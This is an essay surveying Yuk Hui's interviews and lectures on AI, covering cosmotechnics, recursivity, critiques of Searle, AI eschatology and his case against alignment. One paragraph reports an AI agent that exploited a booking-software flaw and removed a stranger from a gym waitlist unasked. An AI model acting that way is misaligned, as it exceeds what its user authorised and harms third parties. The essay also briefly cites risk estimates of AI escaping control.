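# Yuk Hui's interviews and public talks on artificial intelligence and technology

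## Yuk Hui, his public platforms and his two main ideas

Yuk Hui is a philosopher of technology from Hong Kong whom newspapers, art institutions and universities on several continents now consult about artificial intelligence. In *Entrevista com Yuk Hui* (2021), he told the Brazilian philosopher Jelson Roberto de Oliveira that he came from a family specialising in Chinese medicine, grew up in Hong Kong under British rule and trained in computer engineering. He then spent fifteen years studying philosophy and working in England, France and Germany. He wrote his doctorate at Goldsmiths College in London under the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Yuk Hui* also lists a habilitation, the German qualification for a professorship, from Leuphana University. He is now Professor of Philosophy and Chair of Human Conditions at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and already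 held that title when he gave the lecture *Philosophy after Automation* (2023) in Taipei.

Hui uses two concepts of his own, cosmotechnics and technodiversity, in most of what he says about AI. This includes his account of AI as a recursive machine (one that keeps feeding its earlier results back into itself) and his doubts about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He has explained both concepts many times, mostly to general audiences.

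### Public appearances

- 19 June 2020: the magazine Noema published a conversation between Hui and its editor-in-chief, Nathan Gardels, on Chinese and Western philosophies of technology. The Gwangju Biennale in South Korea reprinted it as Hui's *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*.
- 23 March 2023: Hui discussed his book *Art and Cosmotechnics* with the art critic Barry Schwabsky at the e-flux Screening Room. The edited text is Hui and Schwabsky's *The Call of the Unknown in Art and Cosmotechnics* (2023).
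- 22 January 2024: the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona, hosted *Yuk Hui & Jorge Carrión* (2024), a debate with the writer Jorge Carrión on how philosophy might interpret AI. In April the centre released a video interview, *Yuk Hui* (2024), on the passage from the industrial to the cybernetic age.
- September 2025: Daniel Birnbaum questioned Hui about his philosophy of technology for the *Artforum interview with Yuk Hui* (2025).
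- 16 May 2026: the Spanish newspaper El País ran an interview about technology companies. ovr.news' *Philosopher Yuk Hui on Tech Control* (2026) summarises its charge as putting control and exploitation ahead of human well-being.
- 29 July 2026: Ivana Ivkovic interviewed Hui for the Dutch Filosofie Magazine about Kant and the limits of AI, the subject of his new book *Kant Machine*, as Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) reports.
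- 5 November 2026: the International House of Japan in Tokyo scheduled a conversation with the game AI developer Yoichiro Miyake. According to Killscreen's *Yuko Hasegawa pairs Yuk Hui with a game AI architect* (2026), the organisers' question was whether AI is better understood as several intelligences interacting than as one.

Hui also lectures often. The *Interview* page of his website lists recent engagements in Santiago de Chile, Toronto, London and Kyoto. In June 2026 he spoke in Tokyo about *Kant Machine* at Waseda University's *Non-human Intelligence, Morals and Perpetual Peace* (2026).

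Miyake is the only engineer among the people above who spoke with Hui. Hui told Schwabsky that engineers are hard to talk to about epistemology (the theory of what we can know and how) because efficiency and speed still dominate their field.

### Cosmotechnics

Hui defines cosmotechnics as the "unification between the cosmic order and the moral order through technical activities". He used this wording in his 2016 book *The Question Concerning Technology in China* and repeated it to Oliveira five years later. The cosmic order is a culture's picture of how the world is ordered, and the moral order is its sense of how to live. On this view, people join the two through activities such as healing, building or navigating at sea.

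His usual example is Chinese medicine. Its physicians reason with yin and yang and the five elements, which are terms from Chinese cosmology, and they aim for harmony within the body. In New Philosopher's *Cultural connections*, André Dao adds the example of Polynesian navigators, who crossed the Pacific mostly by means other than tools.

Hui uses the concept to challenge an assumption he finds in three fields, that technology is fundamentally the same everywhere. In philosophy, he criticizes Martin Heidegger, who distinguished ancient Greek *technē*, a way of bringing something forth, from modern technology, which treats everything as a stock of resources. In the conversation with Oliveira, Hui asked where ancient Indian, Chinese or Amazonian technology fits in that scheme, since it is neither modern nor Greek.

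Hui discusses the anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who described tools as extensions of the organs and as memory stored outside the body. Hui grants that this describes a general human tendency, but it doesn't explain why actual techniques differ so much from region to region.

The historian Joseph Needham asked why modern science did not arise in China or India. Hui complains that later scholars turned this question into a contest over who was ahead in papermaking or metallurgy. He reads Needham as saying that Chinese and Western technology rest on different ways of knowing, so they cannot be compared directly. That seems too strong, since one can compare two furnaces by the iron they produce even if their builders had different ways of knowing.

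Hui likes to present this as an antinomy, a pair of contradictory claims that both seem true. The thesis is that technology is a human universal. The antithesis is that particular cosmologies make each technology possible and also constrain it, so there are many cosmotechnics and no single technology. Montserrat Crespín Perales, a philosopher at the University of Barcelona, argues in *La encrucijada de la filosofía humanística de la tecnología* (2021) that this is not an antinomy, because Hui has chosen the antithesis from the start and so begs the question. She is right that there is no real contradiction, but Hui's answer to Oliveira suggests a more charitable reason. If making tools is universal and the tools people make are local, both claims are true, but of different things. This leaves open how much of the local variation comes from cosmology and how much from climate, materials, trade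 or war.

### China's modernisers and the Daoist robot

China is Hui's main case. After losing the First Opium War, the Qing dynasty ceded Hong Kong island to Britain in an 1842 treaty. As New Philosopher retells Hui's account, the dynasty responded by importing European weapons and industrial machinery as fast as possible while leaving Chinese thought alone. The slogan was "Chinese substance and western function". Hui thinks the plan rested on the false premise that technology is a mere tool that anyone can move from one way of thinking to another, an idea that itself came from the West.

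In Hui and Gardels's *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, Hui says that China's modernisers have for 150 years enthusiastically adopted the Western meaning of technology, which he defines as tools for human dominion over everything else. He contrasts this with two terms from classical Chinese philosophy. *Dao* is the way, the principle that runs through all things, and *qi* means a tool or utensil (a different word from the *qi* that means energy). Hui holds that Chinese thinkers understood the two as a unity, and that in each epoch this unity both drove technology forward and limited it.

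In a Daoist relation to technology, then, a tool would serve something larger than its user's purpose. Hui calls the link between person and cosmos "resonance", Needham's translation of the Chinese *ganying*, and bases morality on it. Someone who ignores this resonance acts against nature, in the sense of the way things are rather than the natural environment. Hui also finds less of a final goal in Chinese thought than in Western thought, so he sees the singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, as a very Western goal. He opposes the single global system that he associates with Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, and wants many starting points instead.

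Gardels then asked what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, given that its main manifestations so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and a surveillance state. Hui replied that those examples miss the point, because a better algorithm for the social credit system, or better 5G, only adds to what he calls mono-technological culture, in which one conception of technology serves everyone. For him, the deeper question is whether Chinese thought could supply a new framework for what the West calls scientific progress.

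The phrase "Daoist robots" comes from people who were teasing Hui. He concedes that it sounds exotic, but uses it to ask how non-European thought might change how technology develops. He adds that the result need not be more advanced machines and could instead be new ways of knowing.

Hui's interview with Gardels, the best-known statement of the idea, does not give even a rough specification for a robot, so an engineer who wanted to act on it would not know where to begin. Hui says explicitly that he is reopening a question, which a philosopher can do without a prototype. But the only working example he gives Gardels of a technology based on a different cosmology is traditional medicine, and he does not discuss how well it heals.

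### Technodiversity

The conversation with Schwabsky is more useful to engineers. Technodiversity, by analogy with biodiversity, is the existence of several technologies with different underlying ideas and aims. Hui told Oliveira that it means rediscovering many cosmotechnics and their histories in place of one universal technology, so for him it is also a task. His discussion of social networks at the end of the exchange with Schwabsky rules out reading this as a call for more competition or for national champions, which is an easy mistake to make.

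Hui considers Facebook, Twitter, WeChat and Russia's VKontakte one technology, although they come from several companies in three countries. Each is built on the assumption that society consists of separate individuals and that a relation between two people is a line between two dots, as in graph theory. Hui thinks this assumption is anthropologically false. He argues that societies begin with groups, because lone individuals would have been eaten by predators before they could found one. Engineers can gather more data or improve the recommendations without changing the model. People who dislike Facebook therefore see two ways out, leaving or building another platform that works the same way, and Hui regards neither as innovation or resistance.

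Two systems therefore add to technodiversity when they differ in what they assume about the world, knowledge or people. A second supplier of the same design adds nothing. Killscreen presents the AI that Miyake described for the video game *Final Fantasy XV* as a practical counterpart to Hui's ideas because it splits the work among three systems. One watches the player and adjusts the game, another acts as the brain of each character, and a third reads the terrain. This division of labour inside one commercial product would count for Hui only if the parts rested on different ideas of what a mind is, and the description doesn't show that they do.

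The social-network example is odd, though, because a network that took groups as its basic unit would pass the test, and nobody would need Daoism to design one. Designers might need only some basic sociology.

### Are the cultures real?

The most common criticism of Hui is that his scheme turns cultures into fixed blocks. Crespín Perales makes this criticism most forcefully. She accuses him of a self-inflicted form of Orientalism, the Western habit of picturing Asia as Europe's opposite. She points to his 2016 book, which describes a Chinese "philosophical mentality" as organic and the Western one as mechanical, and uses "East" to mean China, Japan, Korea and an unspecified "etc." She says specialists stopped using such language long ago. In the 1960s, the Jesuit scholar Gino Piovesana was already warning that phrases like "Oriental mentality" obscure the disagreements within each tradition.

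The Noema interview supports her view. Hui tells Gardels that Chinese thought is fundamentally about relations and Western thought fundamentally about substance. He says that this contrast risks oversimplifying and that generalisations on such a scale have exceptions, but he keeps using it.

Her political argument is weaker. She links Hui to the Japanese philosopher Keiji Nishitani and to a 1942 symposium in Tokyo on "overcoming modernity", whose ideas she ties to Japanese ultranationalism. She also suggests that "fragmenting the future" may be a philosopher's name for economic decoupling between China and the United States. Hui has denied that cosmotechnics is nationalism, fascism or identity politics, and Crespín Perales unfairly treats the denials as a sign of guilt. The denials also fit the rest of what he says, since he told Gardels that a Chinese 5G network cut off from American suppliers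 would change nothing.

Two years after her essay, Hui addressed the general charge in his conversation with Schwabsky, without naming her. He said that anyone who explains differences risks being accused of essentialising, but that this is no reason to ignore the differences. Affirming them is only a beginning, in his view, and it is a mistake to treat them as permanent, since they are historical. He thinks the next step should be an individuation of thinking, a term he adapts from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. In this process, two ways of thought prove incompatible, and the tension forces both into a new arrangement.

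Schwabsky then asked how tightly a cosmotechnics binds an individual. Hui answered that birth hardly binds a person to one, and that what counts is an early "education of sensibility". He mentioned Giuseppe Castiglione, an eighteenth-century Italian who spent half his life in China and combined Western and Chinese techniques at the imperial court, and a Japanese pianist who spent a decade of her youth studying Chopin in Poland. He called the idea that only a Pole can play Chopin "cultural genetics" and said it was the opposite of his own view.

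This answers half of the objection. Hui does not think cultures are permanent or that people belong to them by blood, and readers who say otherwise have misread him. But Crespín Perales also says that the descriptions are inaccurate, and a description can be inaccurate even if it is temporary. The reply assumes that Castiglione crosses a border between two traditions, but she doubts that either was ever uniform enough to have such a border. Hui is more careful about paintings than about civilisations, and his claims about technology would benefit from the same care. In the same conversation, he calls the contrast between Greek form and Chinese formlessness too simple and shows how a Chinese landscape painter reaches the formless through many forms.

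### Cosmologies or practices

The Spanish philosopher Javier Echeverría likes the word technodiversity but disagrees with Hui about where to find it. In *Tecnodiversidad*, Echeverría (2024) treats the technical primarily as a way of doing things. He counts speech, song, dance, swimming, prayer and legal drafting as techniques, many of which need no instrument beyond the body. He argues that philosophers who follow Heidegger overlook them because they start from machines and the question of Being. For Echeverría, technique has no essence and consists only of systems of actions, which people in different places repeat, combine and judge by different values, including efficiency. On geopolitics, he agrees with Hui that technoscience in China differs from technoscience in the United States.

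One advantage of this approach is that an observer can record what people do with a tool without first settling what their civilisation believes about the cosmos. But Echeverría admits that technodiversity, taken this way, seems to have no limit, since almost any repeatable human action could qualify. A world with four near-identical social networks would still be richly technodiverse because people in it also dance and pray, so Hui's complaint about sameness would be hard to state.

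Hui's reply to Schwabsky barely addresses this objection. Echeverría's point is that doing comes before being, not that Hui freezes differences. Hui wants an individuation of *thinking*, and he told Schwabsky that the most profound resistance today is epistemic. Still, the two positions are closer than they sound. Hui's definition includes technical activities, and his best examples, the court painter and the pianist, are people who acquired a practice. He also told Schwabsky that cosmologies go out of date and that he does not want to revive old ones. He recalled a video, shown at a talk in Paris, of an Indigenous man whose iPhone rang while he was explaining an ancient Latin American cosmology at a blackboard. Hui said there must be a problem if the phone and the cosmology have no relation.

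Echeverría could have given the same account. Hui holds that a cosmology enables and constrains what people make, so the two should be related, but he does not say how one would build that relation. WeChat adds to the difficulty. Engineers in China built it, and Hui himself says it has the same model as Facebook, so they adopted a way of building from elsewhere despite the local cosmology. Hui could reply that modernisation had already cut those engineers off from that cosmology. That may be so, but then his evidence that a cosmology can shape a technology comes from medicine, painting and other old arts, and he offers no digital example in these conversations.

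## What kind of machine Hui says AI is

Hui explains what AI is by comparing a clock with a spider. A clock stops as soon as one gear is missing, while a spider that loses two legs regains its balance and keeps walking. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary of his July 2026 interview with Ivana Ivkovic, the clock stands for what Kant called the mechanical and the spider for the organic. Hui argues that self-correcting machines, including AI, have blurred this distinction.

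### From clockwork to feedback

A clock works by linear causality. Each part pushes the next, and nothing at the end of the chain affects the start. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), an essay for the art journal e-flux, Hui calls this kind of machine fragile because it cannot regulate itself. The parts of an organism, by contrast, depend on one another, so the rest of the body can compensate for an injury.

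Cybernetics, the science of systems that regulate themselves by feedback, introduced machines that fit neither description. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Norbert Wiener, who founded the field with others in the 1940s, claimed that such machines had ended the dispute between mechanism and vitalism, the view that life follows a principle of its own. Hui largely accepts this. In an interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink for *On Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), he said that computers, smartphones and domestic robots were "becoming organic".

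Hui means how these machines operate, not what they are made of. "They will not get flesh and blood," he told Ivkovic, adding that flesh and blood would limit them more than help them.

Hui also told Lovink that steam engines are linear machines, but this example is doubtful. James Watt fitted his engines with a governor, a pair of spinning weights that closed the steam valve when the engine ran too fast. Wiener had governors in mind when he named cybernetics. So feedback machines were in use long before anyone had a general theory of them.

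Hui earlier accepted Hubert Dreyfus's critique of AI. In *Técnica, individuación y mediación* (2025), a published dialogue, he recalls first wanting to write a thesis on Heidegger because of it. Dreyfus, an American philosopher, argued that people cope with the world through bodily skill and a feel for the situation, which programs made of explicit rules lack. In *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Hui recast Dreyfus's dispute with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as organism against mechanism, to show the limits of Dreyfus's critique. If machines are no longer mechanical in Kant's sense, a defence of the organic against the mechanical no longer applies to them.

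### Recursivity

Hui uses "recursivity" as his general term for what self-correcting machines and organisms share. He told Lovink that it means looping, but like a spiral. Each pass returns to where the process has been and comes out different, and the whole process moves towards an end that may be closed or open. As a computer science student, he was fascinated by recursive code because a few lines can solve a problem that would take many more lines to solve step by step.

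The second half of the idea is contingency, meaning whatever happens without having to happen, such as an accident, noise in a signal, or an exception to the rule. One unforeseen event can make a linear machine fail, but a recursive system needs contingency. Hui says that organisms absorb accidents and make use of them, and that machine learning does too. A spam filter that lets through a new kind of fraud can catch the next one after someone has marked the mistake. In the 2023 essay, Hui writes that learning machines still need people to tell them which decisions were right, and that companies hire cheap labour in developing countries to do it.

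Hui traces recursivity back to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790) and its account of reflective judgement, which starts from a particular case and searches for a rule not given in advance. A doctor judges reflectively when working out what kind of illness might explain an unfamiliar set of symptoms, but not when applying a known diagnosis to a familiar rash. Hui thinks feedback gives machines a basic form of such reflection, because the result of one operation changes the next. Much of his account depends on this claim, which is also the part most open to objection.

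### Searle's room and Chomsky's engine

Hui first uses recursivity to argue against people who belittle AI. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined himself alone in a room with English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People slip questions in Chinese under the door. Searle knows no Chinese, but by following the instructions he passes back answers good enough to convince the people outside that he understands it. He concluded that a computer running a program for Chinese doesn't understand the language either, because it has syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, but not semantics, their meaning.

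Hui replies that this applies only to a computer that still works like an eighteenth-century automaton, and that Searle ignores the recursive calculation of today's machines. One of his examples of an automaton is the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine that had a man hidden inside and so was more like Searle's room than a clock.

The reply misses Searle's point. The man in the room can follow any instructions, including instructions to go back to an earlier step, keep notes, or rewrite part of the rule book based on his last answer. Hui mentions that Kurt Gödel's recursive functions are equivalent to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, meaning that both can compute the same things. This supports Searle's argument, because a man with a pencil and enough time could compute by hand anything a recursive program computes, without learning any Chinese.

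Hui has a better argument in the same essay, one that doesn't depend on recursion. He takes it from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who holds that a machine's states can be about things, even if not in the way human words are. If Smith is right, Searle has shown that the room lacks human understanding, but not whether it has another kind.

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull described ChatGPT in the New York Times in March 2023 as "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Hui agrees with the description but says that ChatGPT is also recursive. He treats the three as mechanists, like Searle. But a statistical engine is not clockwork, and Hui himself draws the relevant distinction in his later book *Kant Machine*. As David Roome explains in *Book Review* (2026), Hui separates symbolic AI, which follows rules and descends from Descartes,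 from systems that learn from data and descend from David Hume's philosophy of association. He looks to Kant for a path between them. Searle's rule book belongs with Descartes and Chomsky's engine with Hume, so a single reply is unlikely to answer both objections.

### Are all these loops the same?

Alex Taek-Gwang Lee, a South Korean cultural theorist, attacks the concept itself in *The Thinking Machine* (2026), a response to *Kant Machine* that e-flux published on 31 July. In the book Hui calls recursivity the "soul" of generative AI. As Lee reads him, mechanical execution develops into feedback, feedback into learning, learning into reflection, and reflection opens the way to technical autonomy. Lee accepts that these things are historically connected but denies that one principle runs through them. They resemble each other because each depends on an earlier state or result, and they do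 so in different ways and for different purposes:

- **Recursive function:** a function whose definition refers to itself. The factorial of 5 is 5 times the factorial of 4, and so on down to 1. The answer is the same every time, and nothing learns.
- **Recurrent network:** signals travel in circles through a network of artificial neurons, so that something which happened earlier still affects the present state.
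- **Feedback:** information about a system's output returns to the part that controls it, as in the thermostat.
- **Gradient descent:** the usual way to train a neural network. The computer measures the model's error as a number, adjusts the parameters (the numerical settings inside the model) slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a great many times.
- **Token-by-token generation:** a language model calculates which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The system adds one to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

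Lee adds that people confuse training with use. Gradient descent changes a model's parameters during training, but they typically stay fixed once the model is deployed. What a user types affects the current answer but doesn't retrain the model. A company may later decide to use people's reactions in another round of training. Lee argues that confusing these stages makes AI look more autonomous than it is and obscures the datasets, workers, energy and corporate choices behind it.

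Lee's historical case is a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who modelled neurons as switches that either fire or do not and showed that networks of them can carry out logical operations. A network with loops behaves as if it remembered, but it need not represent the past *as* past, and the model doesn't explain how remembering arises in a brain. For Lee, recursion in AI is likewise a form that many operations share, and it doesn't explain any of them by itself. The paper also blurs Hui's distinction between Descartes and Hume, because the first neural networks were already logical devices. Modern language models still mix the two, because engineers fix their architecture and measure of error before training them on any data.

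Most of this is right, and one of Hui's own examples supports it. The recursive code he admired as a student loops, but it is as deterministic as a clock and cannot make use of accidents. An input the programmer did not foresee may well crash it. Gradient descent fits his spiral much better, since each pass starts from the last result and the errors guide the next step. But it normally happens before a model is released, and engineers set its target.

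Lee's point about fixed parameters is a weaker objection to the comparison with the spider, which can walk on six legs without a new nervous system. A language model working as a coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try something else, all with the same parameters, which is a kind of recovery. But the lesson is usually lost with the text of the session unless someone saves it. So Hui is right that AI is not clockwork, and critics who picture a rigid chain of rules are wrong. He has not shown, though, that the various loops are all the same kind of thing, or that enough of them add up to reflection in Kant's sense.

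Hui's vocabulary makes his position harder to understand. Roome reads *Kant Machine* as saying that AI "remains bound to mechanical and statistical operation", while Erasmus University Rotterdam's *prof.dr. Y (Yuk) Hui* lists the Ivkovic interview under a Dutch title that means "AI becomes organic, but not human". Both can be true if "mechanical" means "done by a machine" in the first, and "organic" in the second is contrasted with "mechanical" in the sense of "linear". Hui probably uses the word in both senses, since he told Lovink that the present is an age of "neo-mechanism" in which technical objects become organic.

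### Form, content and the man who forgot nothing

In the 2023 essay, Hui calls machine reflection preliminary and "purely formal", and so not enough to deal with content. In his view, only machines that deal with content could move towards the singularity, which he calls a myth so far.

Hui doesn't define "content". He can hardly be referring to meaning, since he grants that machines have a semantics of their own. He most likely means a grasp of the subject, as opposed to the way people write about it. For example, a chatbot in 2023 could produce a perfectly formed citation of a court case that never took place. Hui was careful to say "not yet", and when he cited Smith's view that AI can reckon but cannot judge, he added that it was hard to say how long the distinction would hold.

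In 2026 he told Ivkovic that larger datasets do not automatically make machines that know more. He illustrated this with "Funes the Memorious", a story by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges about a man who cannot forget any detail and therefore cannot generalise. It irritates Funes that a dog seen from the side and the same dog seen from the front a minute later should have the same name. The story is a good warning about databases, but it does not describe a trained network well. A language model can reproduce some passages of its training text word for word, but it does not keep the whole text, and it has to find regularities to predict new sentences.

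On art, Hui told Schwabsky in their published conversation that a poem by AI always has an end, in the sense of a goal, and that this end is calculable. Schwabsky remarked that AI leaves no unfinished drafts. Hui answered that one can ask for something unfinished, but then being unfinished is the goal. He contrasted this with *shanshui*, Chinese landscape painting, which also moves in loops but towards something nobody can calculate, which he calls the unknown.

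A human poet can also take a commission for a fragment, so having a goal doesn't by itself separate people from machines. Schwabsky gave a better example. Two people once put online a five-thousand-page anthology of computer-generated poems under the names of real poets, including one poem under Schwabsky's name. He accepted it as his own, improved it a little and included it in a book, which the algorithm had not calculated. Hui's contrast works better for a poem that someone orders and accepts as delivered than for one that a writer adopts and reworks.

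Hui is critical of much of the art that people make with data. HOLO's *Yuk Hui Yearns for Substance over Spectacle in Digital Art* (2025) quotes the *Artforum interview with Yuk Hui*, in which he says he is increasingly bored by works that use a random-number generator to turn data into images or sounds. He is criticizing artists here, not claiming a limit on what machines can do. In *Augmentation of the Senses*, an essay for an Australian museum, he also complains that the relation between digital art and its medium "remains unquestioned".

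### Which limits new results can touch

New AI results can overturn some of these limits without affecting others. The claim that machines do not yet deal with content is the most vulnerable. A machine that finds a new proof of a hard theorem casts doubt on that claim.

Hui could call such a proof a triumph of form, because a computer can check a fully formal proof without understanding what a prime number is. But finding the proof requires some sense of which ideas matter, because at every point there are countless valid next steps and nearly all of them are useless. If that is not dealing with content, it is hard to say what would be. A single success would not contradict Hui's remark about data, since he said only that more data does not *automatically* bring knowledge.

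Hui ended the 2023 essay by joking that the technology industry's "industrial prophets" would probably discover that machines predict the future better than they do. A forecasting contest between these executives and machines could test that.

Just before the joke, though, Hui says that insight into future possibilities cannot rest merely on data analysis and pattern extraction. A forecasting score can't refute this, because a forecast gives the odds of an event, while Hui is asking which futures people could imagine and choose. A better poem couldn't refute his view of the poem either, because it would still serve a calculable end. A benchmark also couldn't settle whether feedback should be called "organic". However, none of these claims can be used to predict what the next model will be able to do.

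Hui seems to have moved the limit he sets on AI. In *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge* (2026), published in March, he expects generative AI soon to produce more knowledge than people can, and he thinks competing with it is as pointless as trying to outrun a car. Knowledge of how to live well, and of how to live well together, would remain. e-flux's *Issue 161* (2026) explains that, for him, the absolute limit of AI technocracy is the impossibility of fully automating university education. The limit now concerns what knowledge is for, so the proof of a theorem doesn't refute it.

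But Hui also writes that if people leave it to AI to produce knowledge, that knowledge will have nothing to do with them. Pure mathematics doesn't easily fit this claim. Hardly anyone needs its theorems to live well, yet people who have puzzled over a problem for years still want to know the answer, even if a machine finds it.

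## Catastrophe, alignment and whether machines can be moral

Hui thinks much of the fear of AI repeats a religious story about the end of history. Christian eschatology, the teaching about the last things, covers the return of Christ, the Last Judgement and the end of the world. In the 2023 essay on ChatGPT, Hui argues that people project this story onto machines, imagine a robot revolt, and so miss what is new about the technology.

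### An old story about the end

Hui starts from the German philosopher Karl Löwith, who argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern philosophies of history, including Hegel's, are secular eschatology. Jews and Christians believed that God was guiding history towards a final purpose. Modern philosophers kept the purpose and the one-way movement towards it, but put reason in God's place. Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, objected in the 1960s that this account undermines the legitimacy of the modern age, because part of what is modern doesn't come from theology. Hui likewise argues that talk of the end times obscures AI's own significance.

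But Blumenberg's objection also helps the people Hui is criticising. If modern ideas can have content of their own whatever their ancestry, so can the idea that a machine might escape control, and one has to examine the machines to find out whether the fear of AI is justified. Similarly, the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed in 1931 that the universe had a beginning. His idea resembles Genesis, but astronomers came to accept a version of it because of their measurements.

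Löwith's scheme also fits enthusiasts who await the singularity better than it fits people who are afraid of dying. Hui treats the "end of history" of Alexandre Kojève and Francis Fukuyama as the most secular form of the apocalypse, but an essay in the magazine Letras Libres (2026) keeps the two apart. Its author lists today's fears, including an unaligned superintelligence that takes control of everything, and says that they concern the end of times, not the end of history. For Fukuyama, history ended because it had reached its goal, liberal democracy, whereas human extinction would not fulfil any goal.

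Some of those people now estimate the risk. *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (Open Humanities, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, sees a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called this "not an unreasonable estimate", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a global slowdown. The newsletter raises the possibility that this is all hype, since Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to list on the stock market. Hui, who writes of "industrial propaganda", has a similar suspicion. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to check an estimate, but it doesn't make the risk zero. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten and wants to reduce it does not believe that history has a fixed destination.

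Hui also points out that trains, cars and aeroplanes once caused great fear, and that few people now expect to lose control of them. But people are calm about flying partly because investigators have spent decades studying crashes and engineers have fixed the faults they found.

Hui himself still partly relies on the old story of a fall, a catastrophe and perhaps salvation, although in his version people can still avoid the catastrophe. He borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's account of alcoholism, in which each drink justifies the next until the drinker "hits bottom", for example in a car accident. Those who survive may develop an intimacy with the divine. Hui calls humans "the modern alcoholics" and asks whether they can change direction before they hit bottom.

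### Three proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Hui's essay came out that June and ends with three proposals:

1. Suspend the anthropomorphic stereotyping of machines instead of suspending the development of AI, and develop a culture of prosthesis, in which technology helps users realise their potential and doesn't compete with them.
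2. Stop mystifying machines and humanity. Understand today's technology and fit it to the different ways people live, so that it maintains biodiversity, technodiversity and "noodiversity", the diversity of ways of thinking.
3. Give up the apocalyptic view of history, so that people are free to experiment with ethical ways of living with machines and other nonhumans.

Hui uses "stereotyping" to mean the belief that machines exist to imitate people and then replace them. He draws on Gilbert Simondon to explain the panic. An artisan with simple tools was at the centre of production because the tools could do nothing alone. An information machine organises the work on its own, and people who still think of themselves as the centre feel that they have lost their place. The technology industry adds to this by announcing the end of one job after another. Hui has not softened his view. Erasmus University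 Rotterdam lists a Portuguese-language interview from July 2026 whose headline calls the idea that machines will replace humans stupid.

Hui goes too far when he writes that people were not upset when animals and then steam engines took over their labour. In 1830, farm workers in southern England smashed threshing machines, many of them driven by horses, because the machines took away winter wages they needed, not because they felt a crisis of identity as organisers of information.

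Calling a machine a prosthesis also doesn't help a designer decide which machines to build. Olivia Guest's *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2026) makes finer distinctions. She treats AI as a relationship in which an artefact appears to do human cognitive work, a definition that includes even the abacus and the alarm clock. The relationship can enhance that work (beneficial), replace it (neutral) or displace it (harmful). The same chatbot could enhance one student's thinking and displace another's, so calling it a prosthesis doesn't settle whether it does any good.

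It is also not enough for a machine to serve its user. TechSpot describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him a place in a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software, reserved classes months before they opened for booking, and removed another person from the waitlist without being asked. It worked very well as a prosthesis for him. Hui's first proposal concerns the user's potential and doesn't obviously account for the person on the waitlist.

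People could suspend both AI and stereotypes, though Hui presents these as alternatives. His reminder that acceleration in physics is a change in velocity, which has direction as well as speed, is more helpful. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, makes a similar distinction for AI in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), comparing AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang argues that translation is safe and should go faster, while the computing power meant for systems that nobody understands should go to safer uses. This gives Hui's idea of direction some practical content, but it also means holding back one kind of AI.

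### The argument against alignment

Hui's case against alignment is more recent and more precise. Erasmus University Rotterdam's summary of his July 2026 interview with Ivana Ivkovic contains an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. Norms differ between cultures, and even within a single country.
2. Moral autonomy, in Kant's sense, means giving oneself laws on the basis of reason.
3. A machine always follows rules that someone else has imposed on it. Kant calls this condition heteronomy. Moral autonomy is therefore out of a machine's reach by definition.
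4. So it is the wrong question to ask how to make AI follow human norms. People cannot outsource judgement, either to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell them what they want to hear.

Norms differ, but it is less clear what follows from that. A self-driving car can obey traffic law even though it has to keep left in Tokyo and right in Rotterdam. Other norms hardly vary. For example, people almost everywhere object when a stranger goes through their files. A machine can follow both kinds of norm reliably without a universal moral code. It is harder when people in the same community disagree, for example about what a chatbot should tell a patient who asks about assisted dying. Somebody has to decide, and Hui is right that an engineer cannot simply look up the answer.

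Hui is suspicious of anyone who claims to speak for everybody. He began his CCCB Lab interview with the warning "Whoever invokes 'humanity' wants to cheat", Carl Schmitt's paraphrase of the anarchist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon. The warning clearly applies to companies that promise AI aligned with "human values".

The warning is hard to reconcile with Kant, though, because his moral law binds every rational being. Hui can reply that Kant's law is a test people apply to their rules, not a list of rules, so customs can vary while the test stays the same. Lee notes that Hui acknowledges in *Kant Machine* that morality cannot become a database of prescriptions. But then the argument depends mainly on autonomy, and the variety of norms matters little to it. Even if the whole world agreed on its norms, a machine that followed them would still not be moral in Kant's sense.

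Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also has doubts about alignment. Bertrand (2026), in *What's left for us after AI?*, quotes him as saying that trying to make AI share human values "may very well be a suicidal mistake". Hui's objection is instead that the attempt is based on a misunderstanding of what morality is.

### The Kant test

The second of the three chapters in Hui's *Kant Machine* (2026) is about the moral machine. David Roome explains in his *Book Review* that Hui sets a "Kant test", which asks whether a machine can give itself the moral law, beside Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Hui calls the Kant test the only veritable test, because a machine could imitate moral talk without being moral. Roome takes Hui to show that current systems sound fluent but fail the Kant test.

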